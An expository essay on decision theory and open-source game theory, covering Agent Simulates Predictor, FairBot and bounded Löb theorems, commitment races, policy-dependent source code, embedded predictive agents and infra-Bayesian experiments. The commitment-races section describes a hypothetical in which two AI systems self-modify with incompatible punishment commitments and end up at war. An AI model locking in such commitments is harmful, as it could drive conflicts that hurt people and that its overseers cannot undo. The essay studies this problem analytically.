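Simulating the predictor does not in itself hurt the agent. Two programs could both run the predictor and print the result. The first then takes whichever option pays more given that result, while the second ends with a line that takes one box regardless. The predictor can prove from that last line that the second program takes one box, without following the simulation, so it fills the box. The program gets $1,000,000, even though it has already computed that the box is full and that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

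A UDT1.1 policy could treat the simulation's result as an input, like the sight of a full transparent box, and take one box for either result. The proof-based agents don't separate theorems from observations in this way. When they find a theorem about payoffs, they act on it. Such an agent might prove that relying on very long proofs leads to only $1,000, but its decision rule gives it no way to set those proofs aside.

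One suggestion is for the agent to decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. Nobody has turned this into a general rule. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* comes closer by having the agent choose its policy using an early stage of a logical inductor. If the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce that early choice, the agent can choose a policy while the prediction still depends on its choice.

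The best policy then varies with the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of about

1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = $1,000,050

If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the agent's probability p of one-boxing, the agent averages 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so it should always take one box. These are arguments about the limit, like the others in that post. The first row of the table above has a proof, but for a different problem, in which the agent can't compute the prediction.

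### Is the problem fair?

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Leong asked whether this problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, meaning that only the agent's behaviour affects the outcome. He doubted it, because the predictor is reliable only for agents with simple enough algorithms.

In the formal model, any program that takes both boxes gets $1,000 however it computes, because a predictor with sound axioms never proves that such a program takes only one box. A program that takes one box gets $1,000,000 if the predictor can prove within its limit that it does so, and nothing otherwise, so its payoff depends on how it computes. The problem is therefore unfair to some one-boxers, but not to the agent that simulates the predictor and takes both boxes.

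One reply to Leong listed three equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games with a sequence of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor belongs to none of them. The person who defined these classes had not found a fair class made up of ordinary programs and considered it an open question whether one exists.

In another reply, meant to show that the problem is fair, the problem is repeated over many rounds, and both parties can simulate all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it eventually learns the agent's policy from those rounds, whatever the agent's source code looks like. This works for an agent with a history, but the predictor is then learning from the agent's behaviour instead of reasoning about its code, and the original problem happens only once.

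A third participant saw no reason to define a class that excluded a solvable problem. Leong suspected that any theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. The participant answered that if one theory handles problems like this and another handles the rest, an agent with a combined theory could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the right one. But working that out also takes computation, and unless the predictor can follow that computation, the agent may take one box and find it empty.

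### Programs that read each other's code

When two programs have each other's source code, each can try to predict the other. Suppose they play a single prisoner's dilemma with the twins' payoffs. Levine describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate with each other, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz, who studied such programs in 2004, called this a program equilibrium. Their cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

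FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues studied, cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though there seems to be an infinite regress, since each waits for a proof about the other. To prove that they cooperate, let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.
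2. Each therefore cooperates, and S is true.
3. PA can verify this from the two programs, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

If PA proves only true things about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Its payoffs, compared with CliqueBot's, are:

| Opponent | CliqueBot gets | FairBot gets |
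|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | 2 | 2 |
| Copy with an extra comment | 1 | 2 |
| Program that always cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| Program that always defects | 1 | 1 |

FairBot gives up a point against the program that always cooperates. It has a proof that this opponent will cooperate and could get 3 by defecting, but its code uses the proof only as a reason to cooperate. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor exploits its knowledge of the predictor's answer. If FairBot did the same, its twin could no longer prove that FairBot cooperates.

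Levine also describes programs that simulate their opponents but occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. For example, each program might cooperate outright 1% of the time and otherwise copy its simulated opponent's move. The chain of simulations then runs about 100 levels on average before it reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program above that one cooperates too. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than Löb's theorem and easier to understand.

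### Cooperation with a limited search

FairBot's search has no length limit, so against some opponents it would never stop. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. Most expected both searches to end without a proof.

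His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. It also uses a function E that bounds how much longer a proof becomes when the system proves that the proof exists. Let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose the system proves, for all k,

"if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)"

Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

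For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. The condition follows from the program's code. Logarithms appear because writing k in binary takes only about log k digits. A few extra lines turn a general proof about all large k into a proof about one particular value, and for large k the result fits well within k characters.

Critch's second theorem covers programs that aren't copies. He lets the search limit grow with the opponent's code, to k + G(ℓ) characters for an opponent whose code is ℓ characters long. A program is "G-fair" if finding a proof within this limit that its opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate. The theorem has three conditions:

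- E(c log k) grows more slowly than k, for every constant c.
- The function f lies between these two in its rate of growth.
- G is increasing, and G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ).

Any two G-fair programs then cooperate once both search parameters are large enough. If E grows only in proportion to proof length, which Critch considers realistic, f(k) could be (log₂ k)². An allowance of G(ℓ) = 7ℓ², which grows with the square of the length of the opponent's code, would then be enough.

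These conditions come from the 2016 version. In July 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a list of open problems for Levine. It proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine reports that a version of the theorem for a specially designed proof system now has a machine-checked proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

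Critch uses his result against causal decision theory. In his example, two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A causal theorist can say that either would have done better by printing "defect", since that could not have affected the other's answer. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the better outcome is unattainable. This is a sound reason for submitting FairBot to the game, but a causal theorist can accept that, just as they can accept that it is better to be disposed to take one box.

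### Matchups without a proof

Nobody knows how large the search budget k has to be to guarantee that two FairBots cooperate. Levine's first open problem is to find how much longer a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem may have to be than a proof of its hypothesis. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let someone calculate a sufficient k. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. For a specific system, someone would also have to prove that it meets a condition of Critch's theorem that Levine calls internal domination.

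For many other pairs, even the outcome is unproved. Levine cites a 2022 collection by Critch, Dennis and Russell that includes matchups with conjectured results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean to formalize programs with bounded searches, and either proves the outcome of each pair used in its experiments or lists it as open. According to the paper, the open cases all depend on whether a proof system can show, within k characters, that a given false sentence has no proof of at most k characters.

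A program like FairBot_k defects when its search for a proof fails, so to prove that it will defect, another program has to prove that the search finds nothing. Checking every possible proof would show this, but writing out that check would take far more than k characters.

A program could also act on probabilities. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate that the opponent will cooperate. Two NicerBots would push each other towards full cooperation, but they would not be in equilibrium, since each would gain by cooperating a little less. The post offers this only as a plausible outcome.

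### Commitment races

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome for the programs to prove, but bargaining has many, and the players disagree about which is best. In a game discussed in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

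If ignoring the other player pays this well, both players have a reason to do it. Suppose each can either fix on 9 without looking or wait and predict the other. A player who waits writes 1 against a 9, and two players who wait split the money evenly. If the other player fixes on 9 with probability c, then

Fixing on 9 is worth 9(1 − c)

Waiting is worth c + 5(1 − c)

Fixing on 9 is better as long as c is below 0.8. If both players fix on 9 with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing strategy, but both get nothing in 64% of their games. Each averages $1.80 per game, compared with $5 if both had waited.

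*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general pattern. Agents that care only about the consequences of their actions give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before learning of the other's commitment. What an agent knows when it commits matters more than the time at which it commits. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash.

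Well-meant commitments can also lead to conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and their commitments force them into war.

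Becoming updateless makes the race more urgent, because it means making a great many commitments at once. The agent has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs before becoming updateless. Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who see the danger may commit while they still understand little, because each gains individually by committing sooner, even though all would benefit if everyone thought longer. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

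Some defenders of updatelessness expect it to remove the race to commit, since an agent that chooses its policy well in advance has no reason to fear learning more. But two updateless agents with different priors can still choose policies that clash. Another suggestion is to require a delay before commitments become binding, so that each side can see what the others have announced and withdraw its own. That could start a new race over the decisions to withdraw.

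Oesterheld and Conitzer give mathematical results on a more limited remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, which Levine summarizes. Suppose several people would each tell an agent to play a game as well as it can. They may instead be able to change their agents' options and incentives so that none of the people does worse, without predicting how the agents will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer give examples and characterize such changes by matching outcomes of the original game with outcomes of the modified one. The people must make the change before their agents commit themselves.

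## Decision procedures that do without logical counterfactuals

The proposals so far try to make sense of supposing that a program returned something it doesn't. In 2020 Jessica Taylor argued for abandoning this attempt, because anyone who reasons about a contradictory world long enough will run into the contradiction. She thought critics of logical counterfactuals still had to explain why people want them, and offered two explanations that involve no impossible worlds.

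In her example, a robot learns that its source code is a program A. It believes it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had when it chose and sees that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y on those same observations, but no such world is consistent.

### No fact about the untaken action

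According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is only the sequence of actions the robot takes and observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. While it deliberates, the robot seems to have options because it doesn't yet know what it will do.

A nonrealist agent can still make decisions by looking, while it is uncertain what it will do, for material conditionals of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u" and taking the action with the best guaranteed result, as the proof-based agents do. In Newcomb's program it therefore takes one box. Once it has worked out that A() is 1, every material conditional with the antecedent A() = 2 is true, but by then it has already decided. If a causal theorist complains that the agent left $1,000 behind, the nonrealist replies that there is no fact about what it would have received by taking both boxes.

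Taylor thought the main drawback of this view was a kind of relativism. Which conditionals are informative depends on who is reasoning and how much they have computed. An observer who already knows that A() is 1 can't use the agent's conditionals to judge whether the agent chose well, because those conditionals are all trivial for the observer.

The nonrealist view also has the same problems as proof search. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early can prove spurious counterfactuals, so Taylor thought a nonrealist would probably need the chicken rule. She accepted that this causes problems in Troll Bridge, where the troll punishes any agent whose reason for crossing is that rule. The most natural nonrealist agent also updates on what it has seen, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

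Demski objected that material conditionals are the wrong thing to condition on, citing the happy dance problem, in which conditioning on them makes an agent dance for no good reason. Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on the arrival of the money, and Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. But for an agent that has updated, "if the money arrives, I dance" amounts to "I dance", so the choice of conditional matters only for an updateless agent, and the material conditional still gives that agent the wrong result.

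They also disagreed about whether a nonrealist can talk about a program's response to an input. The statement "A('tails') = pay" can be true or false even if the coin landed heads, so to Demski it looked like a fact about what the agent would have done. Taylor considered it an ordinary mathematical fact about a program. Her answer works for the driver who wants to know how a hitchhiker's program responds to being in the city, but it doesn't help an agent choosing a policy, which has to evaluate responses its program doesn't give.

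Calling counterfactuals subjective also doesn't explain how agents make decisions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant point out that intelligent agents do something in the real world when they decide, whatever the status of counterfactuals. People rarely get into trouble by inferring their own actions in advance, but formal reasoners repeatedly do, which suggests that human decision-making includes a step nobody has yet formalized.

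### A different action means a different program

Taylor had recently come to prefer her other account, policy-dependent source code. Source code is one way of implementing a policy, and the same code can't implement two policies. So if the robot had taken Y, its policy and its code would both have been different, and it would not have learned that its code was A. On this account, the robot's mistake was to hold fixed what it had read about itself while considering a different action.

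Newcomb's problem then needs no impossible supposition. The agent's code becomes an input to the world program:

```
def world(code):
    opaque = 1000000 if run(code) == 1 else 0    # the predictor runs its scan
    choice = run(code)                           # the agent acts
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

Let ONE be a program that returns 1 and TWO a program that returns 2. Then world(ONE) is $1,000,000 and world(TWO) is $1,000, and both are ordinary calculations. An agent that compares them takes one box. If it later reads its code and finds ONE, it can say that it would have found TWO if it had taken both boxes.

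This requires the change of code to reach back before the predictor's scan. Taylor accepted that consequence. If an agent finds that its code is B, it should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and so on back to different initial conditions, random events or even laws of physics. One commenter suggested a smaller change, borrowed from Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals, in which the agent's code is just like A except in the situation at hand. That leaves open when the code changed, and the timing determines the payoff of taking both boxes for an agent whose program is really ONE:

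| How the agent came to run TWO | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers wrote TWO | Empty | $1,000 |
| Someone installed TWO after the scan | Full | $1,001,000 |

Both stories are consistent, so avoiding contradictions doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can use policy-dependent source code and still take both boxes by supposing the late change.

Tracing the change back through history can also miss logical connections. If the same programmers made an agent and its twin, different code for one plausibly means different code for both, and the agent cooperates. But if a stranger on another continent independently wrote the same program, changing what the agent's programmers typed gives no reason to change the stranger's program, whereas FDT would change both.

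*Embedded Agency* raises a more general difficulty. We can ask how different agents would do in a problem only because we have already divided the world into an agent and an environment in which other agents could take its place. Demski and Garrabrant consider making that division most of the work, and the notation world(code) presupposes it. Taylor likewise said that UDT makes sense for problems already divided this way. She proposed policy-dependent source code as a way to interpret UDT in a deterministic world whose physics the agent can learn.

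### Demski's exception-selves

Demski suspected that the proposal only moves contradictions instead of removing them, for example to a conflict between the agent's code and the process by which its programmers wrote it. Taylor answered that tracing the conflict back eventually leads to facts that could have been otherwise, such as initial conditions. She conceded that nobody had worked out the theory, but saw no logical obstacle to doing so, whereas logical counterfactuals face one from the start.

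Demski also asked how the proposal handles familiar problems. Taylor wanted the agent to be updateless about observations but not about mathematics, so it can prove what its code does. She argued that spurious proofs still wouldn't mislead it. Such a proof shows that code A takes the $5, but an agent that imagines taking the $10 also imagines having different code. The proof doesn't apply to that case, so the agent doesn't need a chicken rule. Troll Bridge depends on how the agent imagines its code changing. If it imagines someone inserting a special exception, that could be the kind of dumb reason the troll punishes.

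His most developed objection concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path worth $10 and a right path worth $5. After long experience, it knows that left is better. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that goes right despite that experience, and the most likely worlds containing such a program may be very unlike ours. If going right usually paid $100 in those worlds, the agent would go right for a reward that exists only there.

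Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are at least as odd here, because they require supposing that a money-maximizing program takes the smaller amount. If the agent goes right on the hundredth turn, it is more reasonable to infer that the agent isn't a pure maximizer.

Demski then described a series of "exception-selves". The Nth of them goes left by default, but goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose that 10% of the worlds that produce exception-selves are far more rewarding than the real one. By about N = 10, some exception-self probably lives in a very attractive world. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, going right would make it resemble that lucky agent, so it goes right. It would average

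0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50

a round instead of $10, and would never learn to stop. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason, since Taylor had given no decision procedure. She agreed that unusual decisions would be evidence about how the agent came to exist, and compared the situation to the smoking lesion problem. He found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail on this example.

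Policy-dependent source code thus moves the difficulty into the agent's prior about its own origins. With a suitable prior, the approach handles Newcomb's problem and a single choice between $5 and $10, and because it is updateless, it can pay in counterfactual mugging. Whether it handles the repeated version of the $5 and $10 choice is disputed.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025), defines such a prior precisely. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats its own decision-making as outside the environment. The new agent instead considers whole universes, each a program that generates both the agent's actions and what it perceives. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't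 know which program it is running.

Let h be the history so far, a an action, and e the next percept, which includes a reward. The agent gives each universe λ a weight w(λ | h). When it considers doing a, it updates the weights as if it had seen itself do a, and then predicts:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The agent uses ρ, the weighted average of the universes' predictions, to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose it considers only two universes for Newcomb's problem, one where its program takes one box and finds it full, and one where its program takes both and finds the opaque box empty. Even if it gives the second universe a weight of 70%, conditioning on taking one box leaves only the first, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. The agent is uncertain only about which program it is, and never supposes that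 a program returned the wrong output.

This is EDT applied to one action at a time, so its results depend on whether the prior connects the agent's program with the rest of the universe. If the prior treats the two as independent, the agent defects against its twin, because it behaves exactly like an agent that models itself as outside its environment, as Meulemans and colleagues prove.

### How much similarity is enough?

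In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let α be the agent's probability that the other player is a copy of it. If the other player isn't a copy, it cooperates with some probability q regardless of what the agent does. With the usual payoffs,

Cooperate: 2α + 2q(1 − α)

Defect: α + (1 + 2q)(1 − α)

Cooperating is better by 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks a copy more likely than not.

Over repeated rounds the agents can also learn that they are alike. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, both start with the same α and care only about the current round. Let m_k be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has a weight proportional to α × m_k, because one policy explains both players' behaviour. The alternative needs two policies that both happen to defect, so its weight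 is proportional to (1 − α) × m_k². The agents switch to cooperation, and keep cooperating, as soon as

α > m_k / (1 + m_k)

If m_k falls towards 0.25, for instance, the threshold falls from 0.5 towards 0.2. Agents that start with α = 0.3 defect for a while and then cooperate permanently. Agents that start with α = 0.15 defect forever, even though they are identical to each other.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high α is reasonable because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two different agents. They prove that a prior based on program length always makes the agent's program informative about its environment, but this doesn't guarantee that α is large enough in a particular game.

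In the general setting, an agent that treats itself as outside its environment can also learn to cooperate if its prior gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The agent's predictions can converge on the truth only if its prior gives the true universe some weight. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains other agents of the same kind, because each agent's best policy depends on which policies it thinks the others might have. Adding one agent's policy to the list a second agent considers possible changes the second agent's beliefs, and therefore its best policy. That new policy may be missing from the first agent's list.

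Reflective oracles resolve this circularity by answering questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program and a number p, a reflective oracle reports whether the program returns 1 with probability above p. A halting oracle, by contrast, can answer questions about ordinary programs, but questions about programs that consult a halting oracle require a stronger one.

A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers "yes" half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules permit either answer when the probability equals the threshold. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. No program can compute one exactly, though Leike and colleagues showed that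 some are the limit of a computable sequence of approximations.

With a reflective oracle, the agent's list of universes can include ones that contain agents like itself, and their predictions about one another can all be accurate. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs in its own list of hypotheses can consult. All the agents must share the same oracle or inductor, which gives them a kind of agreement before they meet. With either one, an agent still relies on the prior for what would follow from an action it won't take.

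### Does it reproduce FDT?

Meulemans and colleagues claim that their framework captures "some of the core intuitions" of FDT without logical counterfactuals. They don't model FDT itself, which they consider hard to formalize in their setting. Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, where EDT and FDT agree anyway. Applying their decision rule to the cases that separate the two theories gives a less favourable result:

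| Problem | FDT | Embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Takes one box | Takes one box if its prior links act and prediction |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Cooperates if it thinks a copy likely enough |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains if smoking is still evidence of the lesion |
| Transparent boxes, big box full | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Termite letter | Refuses to pay | Pays |

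In the last two rows the agent has already conditioned on the full box or the letter, and it also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging for the same reason. Being uncertain about its own program makes the agent's suppositions consistent, but doesn't make the agent updateless. The framework therefore reproduces FDT's coordination with copies but not FDT's choices after an informative observation.

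Its treatment of untaken actions also weakens as the agent learns. Conditioning on an action requires that the action have a positive probability, which a sufficiently broad prior ensures. In the limit, however, an agent that always cooperates becomes certain of it, and the probability of defection is zero. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing conditional by approaching the limit through beliefs that still allow defection. Different approaches give different answers. If ε is a small probability that shrinks to zero, both rows below end in certainty that the twins cooperate:

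| Remaining probability ε goes to | What the twin does if the agent defects | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | Defects | 1 |
| Only the agent defects | Cooperates | 3 |

Cooperating is worth 2, so it is the best choice under the first approach but not the second. The example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the first approach. When the theory needs a single standard for all players, it takes as input a distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. This input has the same role as M in UDT or the graph in FDT.

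Experience can't always correct a bad choice of conditional. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies optimal and that the agents' observations never contradict. For example, an agent could believe that departing from its routine would be evidence of living in a disastrous universe, and because it never departs, it never finds out whether that is true. The agent that keeps taking $5 because it expects nothing from the $10 has the same problem. Demski's exception-selves are less of a threat here, because the agent's forecasts become accurate for actions it keeps taking, so it can't keep taking the right-hand path and being disappointed forever. Random exploration might expose the false beliefs, but it can also be dangerous, and Meulemans and colleagues leave finding a safe method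 to future work.

### Scoring each policy by its worst case

One commenter on Taylor's proposal thought that "quasi-Bayesianism", an early name for infra-Bayesianism, had essentially solved the problem of counterfactuals. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose world is too complicated to appear among their hypotheses. Such an agent represents its uncertainty with a set of measures rather than a single probability distribution. It scores each policy by the lowest expected value that any measure in the set assigns to it, then picks the policy with the highest score. The set can depend on the policy, which is how the agent represents a predictor.

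Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems without changing states. In their version of Newcomb's problem the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A policy takes one box with probability p. The predictor reads the policy and has accuracy c, so it expects one box with probability p(2c − 1) + (1 − c). The policy's expected payoff is then

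10 × [p(2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + (1 − p)

Expected earnings rise with p if c is greater than 0.55 and fall if c is less. With c = 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2.

The worst-case rule does not affect that calculation, because the agent knows c. Suppose it knows only that c lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always taking one box then guarantees $5, always taking both guarantees $2, and tossing a fair coin earns $5.50 whatever c is. The coin toss has the best worst case, so the agent randomizes. If it learns that c is at least 0.6, always taking one box guarantees $6 and becomes the best policy.

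These results depend on letting the prediction vary with the policy. A causal theorist could instead use a set in which the probability q of a full box is unknown but the same for every policy. Taking one box would then be worth 10q dollars, and taking both would be worth 10q + 1. In the worst case, q = 0, taking one box pays $0 and taking both pays $1, so the agent would take both. Infra-Bayesianism thus puts the logical connection between policy and prediction into the class of hypotheses, and the designer or a learning process has to get it right.

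Its way of updating does offer something that the embedded agent lacks. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps the value that each measure expected from them and adds it as a fixed offset. In counterfactual mugging, after the losing toss, a policy of paying keeps an offset of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from the winning side. Its total is

0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

compared with $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. The theory then rescales the updated beliefs, and this step matters. If the agent rescaled each policy's beliefs separately, it would subtract each policy's own offset, and it would refuse like an ordinary Bayesian. The commenter who recommended the approach said that it solves counterfactual mugging, but Aryal and colleagues didn't include that problem in their experiments.

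### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues ran the Newcomb experiment at a range of predictor accuracies, averaging results over 1,000 episodes. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, as the formula requires. But the programmers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting policy and prediction, so it had nothing to learn. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that chose among policies with the same formula would have done equally well. The claim that the agent does better than causal decision theory (CDT) rests on an argument about what CDT recommends, and they acknowledge that EDT takes one box too. They report that the agent also finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some of which require randomizing.

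Aryal and colleagues' other tests use bandits, slot machines with several arms, and involve no predictor. In four ordinary two-armed bandits, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single measure matched a Bayesian agent exactly, as it should. In another test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an adversary could change both at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round. At worst, it would earn 0.3 a round less than arm 1 would have paid, while a Bayesian whose prior favoured arm 1 could earn 0.5 a round less than arm 2 would have paid. Aryal and colleagues used extreme priors here and note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

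The most informative test has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents do, and they either act greedily on their beliefs or use Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from those beliefs. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world:

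| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
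| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and has a lower median regret than Thompson sampling with that prior. It has a large advantage only over Bayesians with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution makes its median regret about 100 times that of a greedy Bayesian with the right prior.
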